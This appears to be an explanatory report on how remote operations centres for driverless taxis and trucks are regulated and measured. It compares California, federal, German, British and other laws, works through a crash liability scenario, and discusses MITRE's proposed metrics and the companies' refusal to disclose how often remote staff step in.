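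As it stood in June 2026, a bill sponsored by the service workers' union SEIU would have required remote assistants for vehicles on California's roads to work in the United States and hold a California licence. The Assembly Committee on Transportation objected in *SB 1246* (2026) that assistants don't perform the driving task, and that the rule would also exclude Americans in other states. The Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, likewise criticised the bill for treating assistants and remote drivers alike. The version that became law in September applies the location and licence rules only to remote drivers, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

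Truck developers face more pressure. The BUILD America 250 Act, a federal transport bill, would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to work in the United States and hold a commercial driving licence (Sidley, *The BUILD America 250 Act*). A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). In August, the driverless-truck developer Bot Auto committed to using only assistants based in the United States as it expands (Guthrie, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, 2026). The company presented this as a safety measure, but it would also satisfy the bill's location rule. Ordinary robotaxis are too small to count as commercial motor vehicles, so neither the California law nor the federal bill would stop Waymo from using assistants in the Philippines.

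## Meeting the law on remote operation

Lawmakers regulating remote operation have to decide who counts as the driver, who pays after a crash, what remote staff must be able to make a vehicle do, how fast they must respond and what the company must report. They also have to decide what licences the staff need and where they can be located, the two questions that have caused the loudest arguments about remote staff.

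Deciding who counts as the driver is difficult because traffic law places most of its duties on the driver. If nobody counts as the driver, a police officer has nobody to fine and an injured cyclist has nobody obvious to sue. If the remote assistant does, a person who saw the street for ten seconds is responsible for everything the software did. The usual compromise is to treat someone who steers remotely as a driver, but not someone who only assists, and to put the remaining duties on a company.

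### California's two kinds of remote staff

In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), California's DMV calls the rules it adopted in April 2026 the most comprehensive in the country. The staff rules are in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial fleets.

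Anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time counts as a remote driver. A remote assistant may advise the vehicle, set it new goals or alert it that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. The rules are much stricter for drivers:

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years |
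| Driving record | No standard set | At most one violation point; no blame for an injury crash; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| State permit | None | Remote Driver Permit |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific rule | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |

The California DMV told the legislature that a foreign licence counts as valid, so staff may work abroad, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

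Waymo's unused tool for clearing a fast lane falls near the boundary between the two roles. Its operator prompts a stopped taxi to creep forward at fixed steering angles, so they can't steer freely but arguably perform part of the driving task. If the DMV agreed, the few people trained on the tool would need Remote Driver Permits.

California requires every remote assistant to be able to immobilise a vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path, after which the vehicle does nothing by itself. A driving system may reject a bad route that an assistant suggests, but the rule would have little effect if the system could also reject an order to stop. The required stop can be dangerous, because the vehicle may halt in a live lane, as Apollo Go's taxis did in Wuhan.

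Assistants must also follow instructions from first responders, and during a traffic stop they may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to. For heavy trucks, staff may not choose a diversion using only a consumer map such as Google Maps, which doesn't show where a truck of that size may legally go.

California sets no staffing ratio, but a company must describe how it assigns requests and determines how many people must be available. Its safety case, the structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, must also give the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant and explain how the company tested that its operation can cope with those delays. Tesla and Aurora gave Senator Markey no latency figures. The rule sets no limit on latency, so its value depends on how hard the DMV questions the company's explanation.

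### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, gave companies running driverless vehicles duties towards the emergency services, and the DMV wrote these into its rules. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device for officials standing next to it, which the company must answer within the same time.

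The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a receptionist who takes a message wouldn't satisfy the rule. This makes the rule harder to meet when many calls come in at once than a target for answering calls alone. During San Francisco's power cut, each of the dispatchers' 31 calls would have needed someone who could see what the taxis were doing.

Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, which names an area that its vehicles must leave or stay out of. The rules define no other kind of avoidance area. The company has two minutes to send the order to its fleet, but a taxi already inside the area may need much longer to get out.

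The 30-second and two-minute limits apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Companies testing heavier driverless trucks must still give the emergency services a dedicated number, but the testing rules don't set a time limit for answering it. This gap is strange because a stopped truck blocks more of the road than a taxi does.

Police can't fine an absent driver, so California lets them issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when its vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation notes that the notice carries no specified penalty and that police have no clear way to check whether the company handed it over. A human driver would be fined and eventually lose their licence. The DMV has discretion to restrict a company's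 hours, area or fleet size, which could hurt the company far more than a fine.

### What the reports leave out

California used to require companies to report disengagements, which are occasions when the software or a test driver switched the driving system off. It now requires them to report immobilisations, which are more useful for judging a remote operations centre. Each report includes how long the vehicle was stopped, what the company tried before someone moved it manually, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilised at once.

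However, a vehicle counts as immobilised only if it stops in an active lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A taxi that waits 20 minutes for an assistant and then drives away by itself doesn't count. Waymo says its taxis drove on by themselves after all but about 64 of their 1,593 long stops during the power cut, so at most those 64 would have met the definition.

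The definition also makes remote driving look worse than remote advice. A company has to report an immobilisation if a remote driver moves a stopped car out of a traffic lane, but not if an assistant gets the same car moving by approving a path. A regulator comparing the two companies would need to know how long each car stood still.

California requires companies to report crashes in the format the federal government uses, whatever permit they hold. The state will keep that requirement even if the federal government drops its own.

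### What changes in July 2028

SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, fills some of these gaps, but its requirements don't apply until 1 July 2028. It requires remote drivers to work in the United States, and companies to send "local incident technicians" to crashes and obstructions as soon as they learn of them. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), these technicians must be able to move or tow the vehicle. That would have helped on the Fourth of July, when, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, Waymo taxis ran out of charge in San Francisco's traffic and needed towing.

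If a whole fleet fails, the company must immediately tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what condition they are in. It must record obstructions as well as immobilisations and submit those records every quarter. The DMV will publish summary figures for each company. If "obstructions" covers taxis that eventually drive on, the public would learn about long waits that the present definition leaves out.

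The penalties look weak. A city can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle when a driverless vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the power cut would qualify, but a 25-minute delay wouldn't, even though a patient whose heart has stopped can't wait five minutes. Waymo gives about 50 rides a minute, so if the average fare were $20, ten minutes of fares would cover the maximum penalty for one vehicle.

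An earlier version of the bill required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to a legislative analysis, but lawmakers dropped this stricter rule. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 taxis would need 1,000 people on duty, and Waymo had about 70. The final law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to its official digest, published by CalMatters. This should keep the communications link from becoming the bottleneck, but a company could still have more open channels than people to answer them.

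### Federal law covers the vehicle more than the desk

No federal statute specifically addresses the safety of driverless vehicles. Federal law sets standards for vehicle equipment and requires companies to report crashes, while states license drivers. Remote assistants are neither equipment nor, under most definitions, drivers, so they usually fall outside both the equipment standards and driver licensing.

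Trucks are different because the US federal government also regulates how haulage companies operate. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that one House committee and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration handle how commercial vehicles operate, while another committee and NHTSA handle vehicle design. Congress can therefore write rules for staff at truck centres without writing any for staff at taxi centres.

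The BUILD America 250 Act would require dispatchers, remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to work in the United States or one of its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A centre in Guam would therefore comply, and its staff could cover nights on the US mainland during their own daytime.

For cars, the main proposal has been the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles and would have major implications for state and local rules. A House subcommittee sent it to the full committee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11 (FastDemocracy, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026), whereas the vote on the truck bill was 62 to 2.

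Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a third bill, H.R. 10033, in August. It would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support first responders. The Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance in this Congress. In its September strategy for automated vehicles, the Department of Transportation promises to work on performance standards for driving systems, but the strategy creates no binding duties. For now, a robotaxi company's legal duties regarding its remote staff's work depend mostly on which state it operates in.

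### Germany puts the vehicle's check into law

According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since 28 July 2021 and detailed operating rules since 1 July 2022. Under the Road Traffic Act, each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off its driving system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor isn't the driver and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

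The Act sets out how the vehicle and supervisor must interact. Suppose a shuttle can pass a parked van only by crossing a solid line. Because continuing would break a traffic rule, the shuttle has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data the supervisor needs to assess the proposal. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

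American developers describe a similar check as a feature of their designs, whereas in Germany a vehicle can't be approved without one. But requiring the check doesn't improve the information it uses, so an error like the one about the school bus in Austin could still pass it.

Germany also requires the vehicle to store the times at which a supervisor approved manoeuvres, the commands it received from outside and details of the connection, including latency. These records would make it much easier for investigators to tell whether a wrong answer came from an old picture.

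Germany regulates remote driving separately from vehicles that drive themselves. The ordinance, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), is dated 16 July 2025. It took effect on 1 December 2025 as a trial limited to five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Bird & Bird's *Germany* describes it as covering people who drive vehicles from a control centre. This is Vay's business, which fits badly into a law about self-driving vehicles. The time limit is sensible because there is so little evidence on safe latency, provided that the authorities collect some before 2030.

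### Britain plans to license the operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities between two kinds of company. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must also oversee it and deal with problems such as breakdowns. A remote operations centre would normally belong to the operator. This split suits fleets in which one company builds the driving system and another runs the vehicles.

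Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A fleet monitor looking at a dashboard wouldn't stop a vehicle from meeting this test, but someone watching a single taxi's video, ready to brake, probably would. The test sensibly stops a company from calling a remotely supervised car self-driving, but it could also discourage close supervision of a new service.

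The Act became law in May 2024, but the operator licensing scheme depends on regulations that ministers still have to complete. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot passenger services before then. A company planning a British centre therefore knows it will need a licence, but not yet exactly how many staff it must have or where they may work.

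### The UN regulation and other national rules

The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, which covers vehicle approval, requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a safety case and report on how its vehicles perform in service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. If adopted then, it would take effect in early 2027 under the forum's usual timetable. It would require developers to show that the vehicle and its remote support work together safely, but would leave liability and staff licensing to each country.

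Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless services from April 2023. A company needs a permit from the local public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely and look after several vehicles. The company must also send someone to the scene after a crash. California won't require anything comparable until 2028.

China's Ministry of Transport set a ratio in trial guidelines issued in December 2023. A fully driverless taxi may rely on remote safety staff if the city government agrees, with at least one person for every three vehicles. California's lawmakers considered the same ratio and dropped it. The ratio suits staff who each look after a fixed set of vehicles, but if they worked from a shared queue, most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

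Australia has so far only proposed a national law. It would place safety duties on both the company responsible for the driving system and the remote operator. A contractor running the centre couldn't then claim that a badly trained assistant was the developer's responsibility. Their duties would still need to be clearly divided, or each could blame the other after a crash.

### One crash under three laws

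Suppose a company runs a driverless taxi service with its own vehicles. One taxi stops behind a broken-down lorry and sends a remote assistant a plan to cross the centre line to get past. The assistant, an agency worker in Manila, approves the plan without noticing an approaching motorcycle, which the taxi's sensors also fail to detect. The taxi pulls out and hits the motorcycle, breaking the rider's leg.

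| Question | California, now | Germany, now | Great Britain, once the Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the assistant driving? | No | No | No |
| Could the assistant do this job from Manila? | Yes, with a valid licence and the right training | Only if the assistant met the German qualification rules | Depends on unfinished licensing rules |
| Whom does the rider claim from? | Whoever the rider can show is legally responsible | The taxi's keeper, without proving fault | The taxi's insurer, without proving fault |
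| Who answers to the regulator? | The permit holder | The keeper and the manufacturer | The self-driving entity and the operator |

The rider's position differs most. In California, a company must prove that it can pay damages, up to at least $5 million during testing, but the DMV's rules don't determine whether it owes the rider any. The rider would have to show that the assistant was careless, that the company trained or supervised its staff badly, or that the taxi was defective. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness. But because the assistant works for an agency, the company and the agency could spend months arguing over which of them is the employer.

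In Germany that argument wouldn't delay the rider's compensation. With few exceptions, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, up to €10 million when an autonomous driving system is in use. The keeper could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, arguing that the taxi should have refused a dangerous manoeuvre, or from an assistant who was at fault. In Britain, the insurer would pay first under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and then pursue whoever was responsible.

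SB 1246 wouldn't require this assistant to work in the United States, because approving a path isn't remote driving. Different rules would apply if the assistant in Manila had steered the taxi round the lorry. In California, the assistant would already need a Remote Driver Permit, and from July 2028 couldn't do the work from Manila. In Britain, the taxi would no longer be travelling autonomously, so the rider's claim would fall under the ordinary law on careless driving and motor insurance. In Germany, the remote driving ordinance would apply instead of the rules on technical supervision, but the keeper would still be liable to the rider.

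## Measuring a centre's performance and deciding what to publish

Legally required reports can miss problems at a centre, such as long waits for an answer. A company that wants to find these problems needs its own measures and has to decide which to share with regulators and the public.

Many companies may have no formal programme for measuring their centre's performance. Rudin and colleagues cite a poll of cybersecurity operations centres in which only half had one. They advise vehicle companies to design a programme before the fleet starts work, and to collect only figures that somebody will use to make a decision.

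### Ten metrics

Their review proposes ten metrics that should suit any centre, however the company organises it:

| What it reveals | Metric | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles | Response time | How long each unplanned stop in the road lasts, until the vehicle moves or a crew recovers it |
| | Recoveries | Each time a local crew has to go to a vehicle |
| Harm | Disrupted emergency responders | Each time responders change their route or their work at a scene because of a vehicle |
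| | Collisions involving remote assistance | Each collision that happens just after a remote assistant took part |
| | Forced stops | Each time staff tell a vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition |
| Fleet commands | Avoidance area delay | Time from learning that an area is needed to sending it to the fleet |
| | Avoidance area violations | Each time a vehicle enters an area already in force |
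| Learning | Repeated incidents | Each incident with a cause that the company had already identified |
| Availability | Centre downtime | Time when the centre's functions, and not just one building, are unavailable |
| | Fleet downtime | Time when the fleet is out of service |

A growing fleet will have more of almost everything in the table, so Rudin and colleagues want companies to divide the totals by miles driven, fleet size or number of staff. Miles are a poor choice for some of them. A company that adds quiet suburbs to its service would disrupt fewer ambulances per mile without handling any of them better. These denominators follow the risk more closely:

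| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | Total time stopped | Unplanned stops | Many short stops hide a few very long ones |
| Recoveries | Crew call-outs | Miles driven | A taxi that a firefighter moves doesn't count |
| Disrupted responders | Disruptions | Encounters with emergency vehicles or scenes | The company may never learn that a fire engine took another street |
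| Collisions involving remote assistance | Collisions | Answers that vehicles acted on | A dangerous mistake that ends without a collision doesn't count |
| Average avoidance area delay | Total delay | Areas requested | The clock may start only when someone answers the phone |
| Repeated incidents | Incidents with a known cause | All incidents | A narrow definition of the cause makes a repeat look new |

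The gap in the recovery count matters because firefighters and police often deal with stuck vehicles themselves. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on what driverless vehicles do when they can't continue, reports that many of the incidents it reviewed required first responders to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand. A company with slow crews could therefore have fewer recoveries than one with fast crews, because first responders would deal with more of its vehicles before its crews arrived.

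Collisions are also too narrow a measure of bad advice. In January 2024 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco entered a junction against a red light after a remote assistant gave it the wrong instruction. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the taxi. A strict count of collisions would leave this out if the two vehicles never touched. It would certainly leave out the incident in Austin in which a Waymo taxi passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The most serious omission from the list of ten metrics is how often assistants are wrong.

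The Austin violations also show how much a count of repeated incidents depends on the definition of the problem. The violation on 12 January, which involved a wrong answer from an assistant, was a repeat if the problem is "taxis pass school buses" but a new problem if it is "the software misjudges a waiting bus". The broader definition is better for measuring whether children are safer, and the narrower one for checking whether a repair worked.

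Forced stops and downtime are harder to interpret because a higher number can be a good sign. Staff who watch closely will stop more vehicles, and a company that suspends its service before a storm has more downtime than one that keeps running. Managers should not have to meet a target for either.

### A good average and a blocked road

Suppose two centres each have 1,000 unplanned stops in a week. At centre A, 960 stops last 20 seconds and 40 last 25 minutes. At centre B, every stop lasts 90 seconds.

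| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 79 s | 90 s |
| Median | 20 s | 90 s |
| Time within which 95% of stops end | 20 s | 90 s |
| Time within which 99% of stops end | 25 min | 90 s |
| Stops longer than two minutes | 40 | 0 |

Centre A has the better average, but almost six times a day one of its vehicles stands in the road for 25 minutes, long enough to trap a bus or an ambulance in a narrow street. Those 40 stops account for three-quarters of the time that A's vehicles spend stopped, but they don't show up even in the 95% figure.

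Rudin and colleagues mention a simpler version of the metric that counts only stops longer than two minutes. They prefer figures that describe the whole spread of stop lengths, because a count based on a fixed threshold doesn't distinguish a three-minute stop from a 25-minute one. Waymo's total for the San Francisco power cut, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, has this weakness.

The metric also excludes stops caused by congestion, and a company has some freedom to decide which stops count as such. If one taxi blocks a street and five more queue behind it, the company could record one unplanned stop or six. Counting all six would better reflect conditions on the street.

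### Why each software release needs its own figures

Rudin and colleagues warn that retraining an AI model can produce entirely new behaviour. Results from before and after a software release therefore shouldn't be averaged together, because the average may not describe either release.

Suppose staff normally have to force 2 stops per 100,000 miles. A new software release raises this to 6, but vehicles running it account for only a tenth of the fleet's miles so far. The fleet's average rises to 2.4, which could pass for normal weekly variation. Separate figures for each release would show that the new one has three times the usual rate, and the company could withdraw it before the other vehicles received it.

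A combined average could also hide problems with the centre's own tools, such as a new screen that helps assistants answer faster but leads them to misread more signals. A company that changes the screen and the driving software in the same week won't know which change affected the results. It could avoid this by giving the new screen to half the assistants first.

Separate figures are each based on fewer miles, which makes rare events harder to measure. If collisions involving remote assistance happened once in 10 million miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have one or two during a four-week release. That is too few to show whether the release had doubled the risk. For an early warning, the company has to use more common events, such as forced stops or answers that a second reviewer marks as wrong.

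### The number that seven companies withheld

How often vehicles ask for help is not among the ten metrics, although it is the figure that people outside the industry most want. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies how many remote assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip. He also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Their letters dealt with the question in different ways:

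| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies measure it differently, and the numbers "could be misleading" |
| Motional | Gave the share of one type of request, but no total |
| Nuro | Gave no figure, citing security, privacy and confidentiality |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets in general |
| Waymo | The rate per mile has fallen, but the figure is a trade secret |
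| Zoox | Gave no figure |

Two arguments in Waymo's letter are hard to reconcile. The company says the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its driving system performs, but also that disclosing the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. Waymo may mean that the number is useless for comparing companies but informative about one company over time. That would be reasonable, but regulators could then learn from the trend too.

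Waymo's published figures put a rough ceiling on how often assistants answer its vehicles. With seventy people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or less than 11 seconds for each of the fleet's four million weekly miles. If each answer took 45 seconds, assistants who were never idle could give about one every four miles. The true rate could be far lower.

### The case for disclosure

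The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that lawmakers, regulators and the public need to know how often vehicles get help to understand the risks. On 31 March, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency". His office also announced that he would introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements".

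Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, thinks companies keep the figure quiet because it would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", Futurism reports. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, has warned that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026). If she is right, every session is another opportunity for a mistake, which is a good reason to find out how many sessions there are.

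Philip Koopman also wants more openness. He argues that because remote assistants make decisions that can hurt people, states should make companies keep logs that others can audit, showing who took part in each session. But in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025), he warns that counting requests is "counterproductive to safety" if it pressures companies to minimise them. He thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle didn't detect that it needed to ask for help.

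### The case against a simple count

Rudin and colleagues reject the number of requests as a metric for a similar reason. They imagine two fleets of identical vehicles that both encounter a vehicle blocking a two-lane road with a double yellow line. One company requires its vehicles to request permission to cross the line. The other has tested the manoeuvre extensively and lets its vehicles cross without permission. Both fleets get past safely every time, but the first makes far more requests. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the difference reflects only how much risk each company tolerates, and that the fleet with more requests may be the safer one.

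Their example shows that a high rate isn't proof of a weak driving system, which is a problem for Cummings's argument. But the example depends on the second company having done its testing. If that company removed the request to save on staff, its low rate should worry a regulator. The total would be low in both cases, so it is a bad basis for ranking companies. That is a reason to publish more detail rather than nothing.

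Waymo reported in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its taxis had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This figure covers the whole system, including any help from people, and is better evidence about road safety than the number of requests for help. But it describes past conditions, so it can't show whether the service would stay as safe with twice as many vehicles per assistant. It also doesn't count cases where a taxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

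### What a breakdown could show

A rate becomes much more useful when the company separates requests by type and outcome. These invented figures are for two fleets, each over a million miles:

| | Fleet C | Fleet D |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Vehicle resolved it before anyone answered | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Person answered: may I pass this obstacle? | 8,500 | 5,000 |
| Person answered: what does this signal, sign or gesture mean? | 1,000 | 3,000 |
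| Person answered: I am stuck, what now? | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers that the vehicle acted on | 1 | 6 |

On these figures, Fleet C is better than Fleet D, although its vehicles ask for help five times as often and a headline based on that rate would make it look less capable. People answer a similar number of requests in each fleet (10,000 against 9,000). Fleet D needs three times as much help with signals, signs and gestures, where a vehicle is least likely to catch a mistake, and its vehicles act on six times as many wrong answers.

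The breakdown also helps with a disagreement between Waymo and Koopman. Waymo says its taxis sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. Koopman replies in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that asking was a waste of time if no answer would change what the vehicle does, and that the person has a part in safety if an answer would change it. The requests that matter are therefore those where the answer changed what the vehicle did. Markey asked about almost exactly these requests in the second half of his question, which received much less attention than the first.

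Companies would first need to count the same things, as May Mobility says. Koopman's classification of human roles is a starting point. It separates making a decision, such as whether a light is red, from responding to an incident, where the vehicle has no particular proposal and someone has to work out what to do. Companies already sort requests for their own purposes. Motional, for example, prioritises them by whether safety is at stake, whether a passenger is on board and how long the vehicle has been stuck.

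Even a detailed table omits the requests that a vehicle should have made but didn't. To estimate how many there were, reviewers would have to watch a random sample of difficult scenes that the vehicle handled alone. They would also need to check a sample of answers to estimate how many errors went unnoticed.

As a sensible compromise, companies could publish the breakdown every quarter, along with their stop times and disrupted emergency responses, and give regulators the underlying logs in confidence. Quarterly totals reveal little about staffing in a particular city or at a particular hour, which competitors could use. Publishing figures on harm alongside requests would also weaken the incentive that Koopman fears, but only partly, because serious harm is rare and might take years to appear.

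### The centre's place in the safety case

A company can also use these figures in its safety case. The argument starts with a broad claim, for instance that a taxi service is acceptably safe in Austin, and divides it into claims narrow enough to test. Rudin and colleagues say that any safety-critical function of the centre belongs in this argument, supported by test results and operating data. For questions about traffic signals, the narrower claims might be:

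- The vehicle asks whenever it can't read the signal. Reviewers can check this by sampling junctions that it crossed without asking.
- The assistant sees a clear and current picture. Image checks and records of the link's delay are the evidence.
- The assistant answers correctly. The company needs audited answers, including answers to rare scenes that it planted as tests.
- The vehicle rejects a wrong answer or can follow it without hurting anyone. Engineers can feed it wrong answers in simulation.
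- The vehicle stays safe if no answer comes. Tests with the link cut off would show this, together with the spread of stop times.

Operating data alone can rarely prove such claims, because ruling out rare errors takes so many answers. To show that no more than 1 signal answer in 100,000 is wrong, a company would need about 300,000 checked answers without an error. A fleet that asked about signals as often as fleet C and drove four million miles a week would take 75 weeks to collect them, and the software would have changed many times by then. Simulation is quicker, and Waymo's letter says the company checks in every release cycle that the system works as designed, which includes refusing unsafe paths, but the letter gives no results.

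Companies and their critics disagree about which of the centre's functions are safety-critical. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance in 2023 stating that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. Aurora says it led the work on the guidance's definitions, and TÜV SÜD used the guidance to audit Waymo. Because the guidance assumes that remote assistance isn't safety-critical, the audit can't show that this assumption is right. Koopman objects that working out the colour of a traffic light is part of the driving task, whoever does it. He considers remote assistance safety-critical if the remote person's decision can harm road users.

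Rudin and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about whether safety depends on remote assistance. They reject request counts as a measure partly because the vehicle always remains responsible for safety, yet they also advise treating remote assistance as safety-critical until proven otherwise. The second position is safer, because a taxi in Austin followed a wrong answer from remote assistance even though the vehicle was nominally responsible for safety.

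A company could apply Koopman's test by replaying recorded requests in simulation with the answers reversed. If the vehicle never does anything dangerous as a result, the company has some evidence that the function isn't critical. Judging whether the cabin is clean would probably pass this test, but answering questions about a school bus or about moving after a crash would fail it. Whether a wrong path round a parked van led to danger would depend on how well the vehicle checks the path.

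Delay needs a separate test because some functions, most clearly the emergency hotline and avoidance areas, do harm when they are late, even if they are correct. The results of both tests apply only to the software that the company tested, so it needs to run them again when a new release changes how vehicles treat advice.

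## How companies and researchers study operations centres together

A company that runs all these tests learns how its own centre performs, but not how it compares with others. If its assistants misread 1 traffic signal in 2,000, managers can't tell whether they have a training problem or are already doing better than everyone else. Rare events are even harder to learn from alone, because a small company might run for years before its first city-wide power cut and then repeat mistakes that a larger company had already made.

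Outsiders can't supply the missing information because companies publish so little. Companies withheld much of what Senator Markey asked for, partly for fear of helping their competitors. A trusted third party can ease that worry by collecting each company's data without showing it to the others.

### MITRE's collaborative

The best-known attempt to study these centres across companies comes from MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government as well as working with industry. In June 2024 MITRE and a group of industry leaders set up the Automated Vehicle Research Collaborative to bring government, companies and academics together on gaps in safety research. MITRE's *Collaborate for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), a two-page fact sheet, describes three workstreams:

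- a common way for companies to collect and share evidence about safety
- a method for checking whether a vehicle obeys traffic rules
- a method for assessing operations centres, with benchmarks for running a fleet safely

The collaborative discloses little about its members or its funding. In their acknowledgements, Rudin and colleagues thank their industry partners for "contributing their time and expertise", but don't name them. Neither the acknowledgements nor the fact sheet states who pays for the work. According to the fact sheet, the collaborative will choose future projects based on the participants' "collective priorities".

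The October 2025 review of operations centres is the main result of the third workstream, and no follow-up seems to have appeared in the 14 months since. It proposes ten metrics, which is a start on a method, but gives no benchmarks, so a centre that measured its average stop at 90 seconds couldn't tell from the review whether that was good.

Companies may be able to get that answer privately. Rudin and colleagues invite them, on the review's web page, to ask about a benchmark analysis of their own centre. This analysis could be very useful to the company, but it would help regulators and competitors only if MITRE later published what it learned.

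### What visits to two centres can show

The review draws on data that MITRE's team collected at two centres, its experts' experience at other centres, and fields that have used control rooms for much longer, including aviation, hospitals, space shuttle mission control and cybersecurity. It groups the results under seven elements: remote assistance, rider and customer support, performance monitoring, incident response, operational resilience, staffing ratios, and organisational culture and models.

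Studying two centres can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Suppose the team had chosen the centres at random and found the same problem at both. If only 22% of all centres had the problem, the chance of this result would still be about 5% (0.22 × 0.22), so it wouldn't rule out a share that low. The team also didn't choose the centres at random, since it describes them as industry-leading.

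The experts' experience extends the evidence beyond two companies. But tools and procedures in this industry change within months, so a former employee's knowledge can be out of date. Rudin and colleagues present the site data and the experts' experience together, so readers often can't tell which source supports a given statement.

Most of the review's advice comes from other fields. Only about three of its 46 references directly concern remote assistance for road vehicles, and at least four are MITRE's own publications. Little had been published on the subject, so it was sensible to look elsewhere. But a lesson from another field is reliable only if the same cause operates in both fields.

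The lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that a system relying on one sensor will fail when that sensor does, applies to driverless taxis as well as airliners.

The advice about checking on vehicles is less practical for a large fleet. Pilots regularly confirm that the autopilot is doing what they expect, and Rudin and colleagues suggest that remote assistants or supervisors could check each vehicle from time to time. But a pilot has only one aircraft to check. Spending 20 seconds an hour on each of 3,000 taxis would occupy about 17 people full time, nearly a quarter of the 70 that Waymo had on duty in February 2026, and each taxi would still be unwatched more than 99% of the time.

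A related suggestion, which looks more practical, is to use software to track slow changes in a vehicle's health. For example, a sensor whose readings are drifting but still within limits could be recalibrated between trips. Some of this analysis could run at the centre, leaving the vehicle's computer free for driving. The approach needs few extra staff, but the review gives no figures for how many faults the software would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

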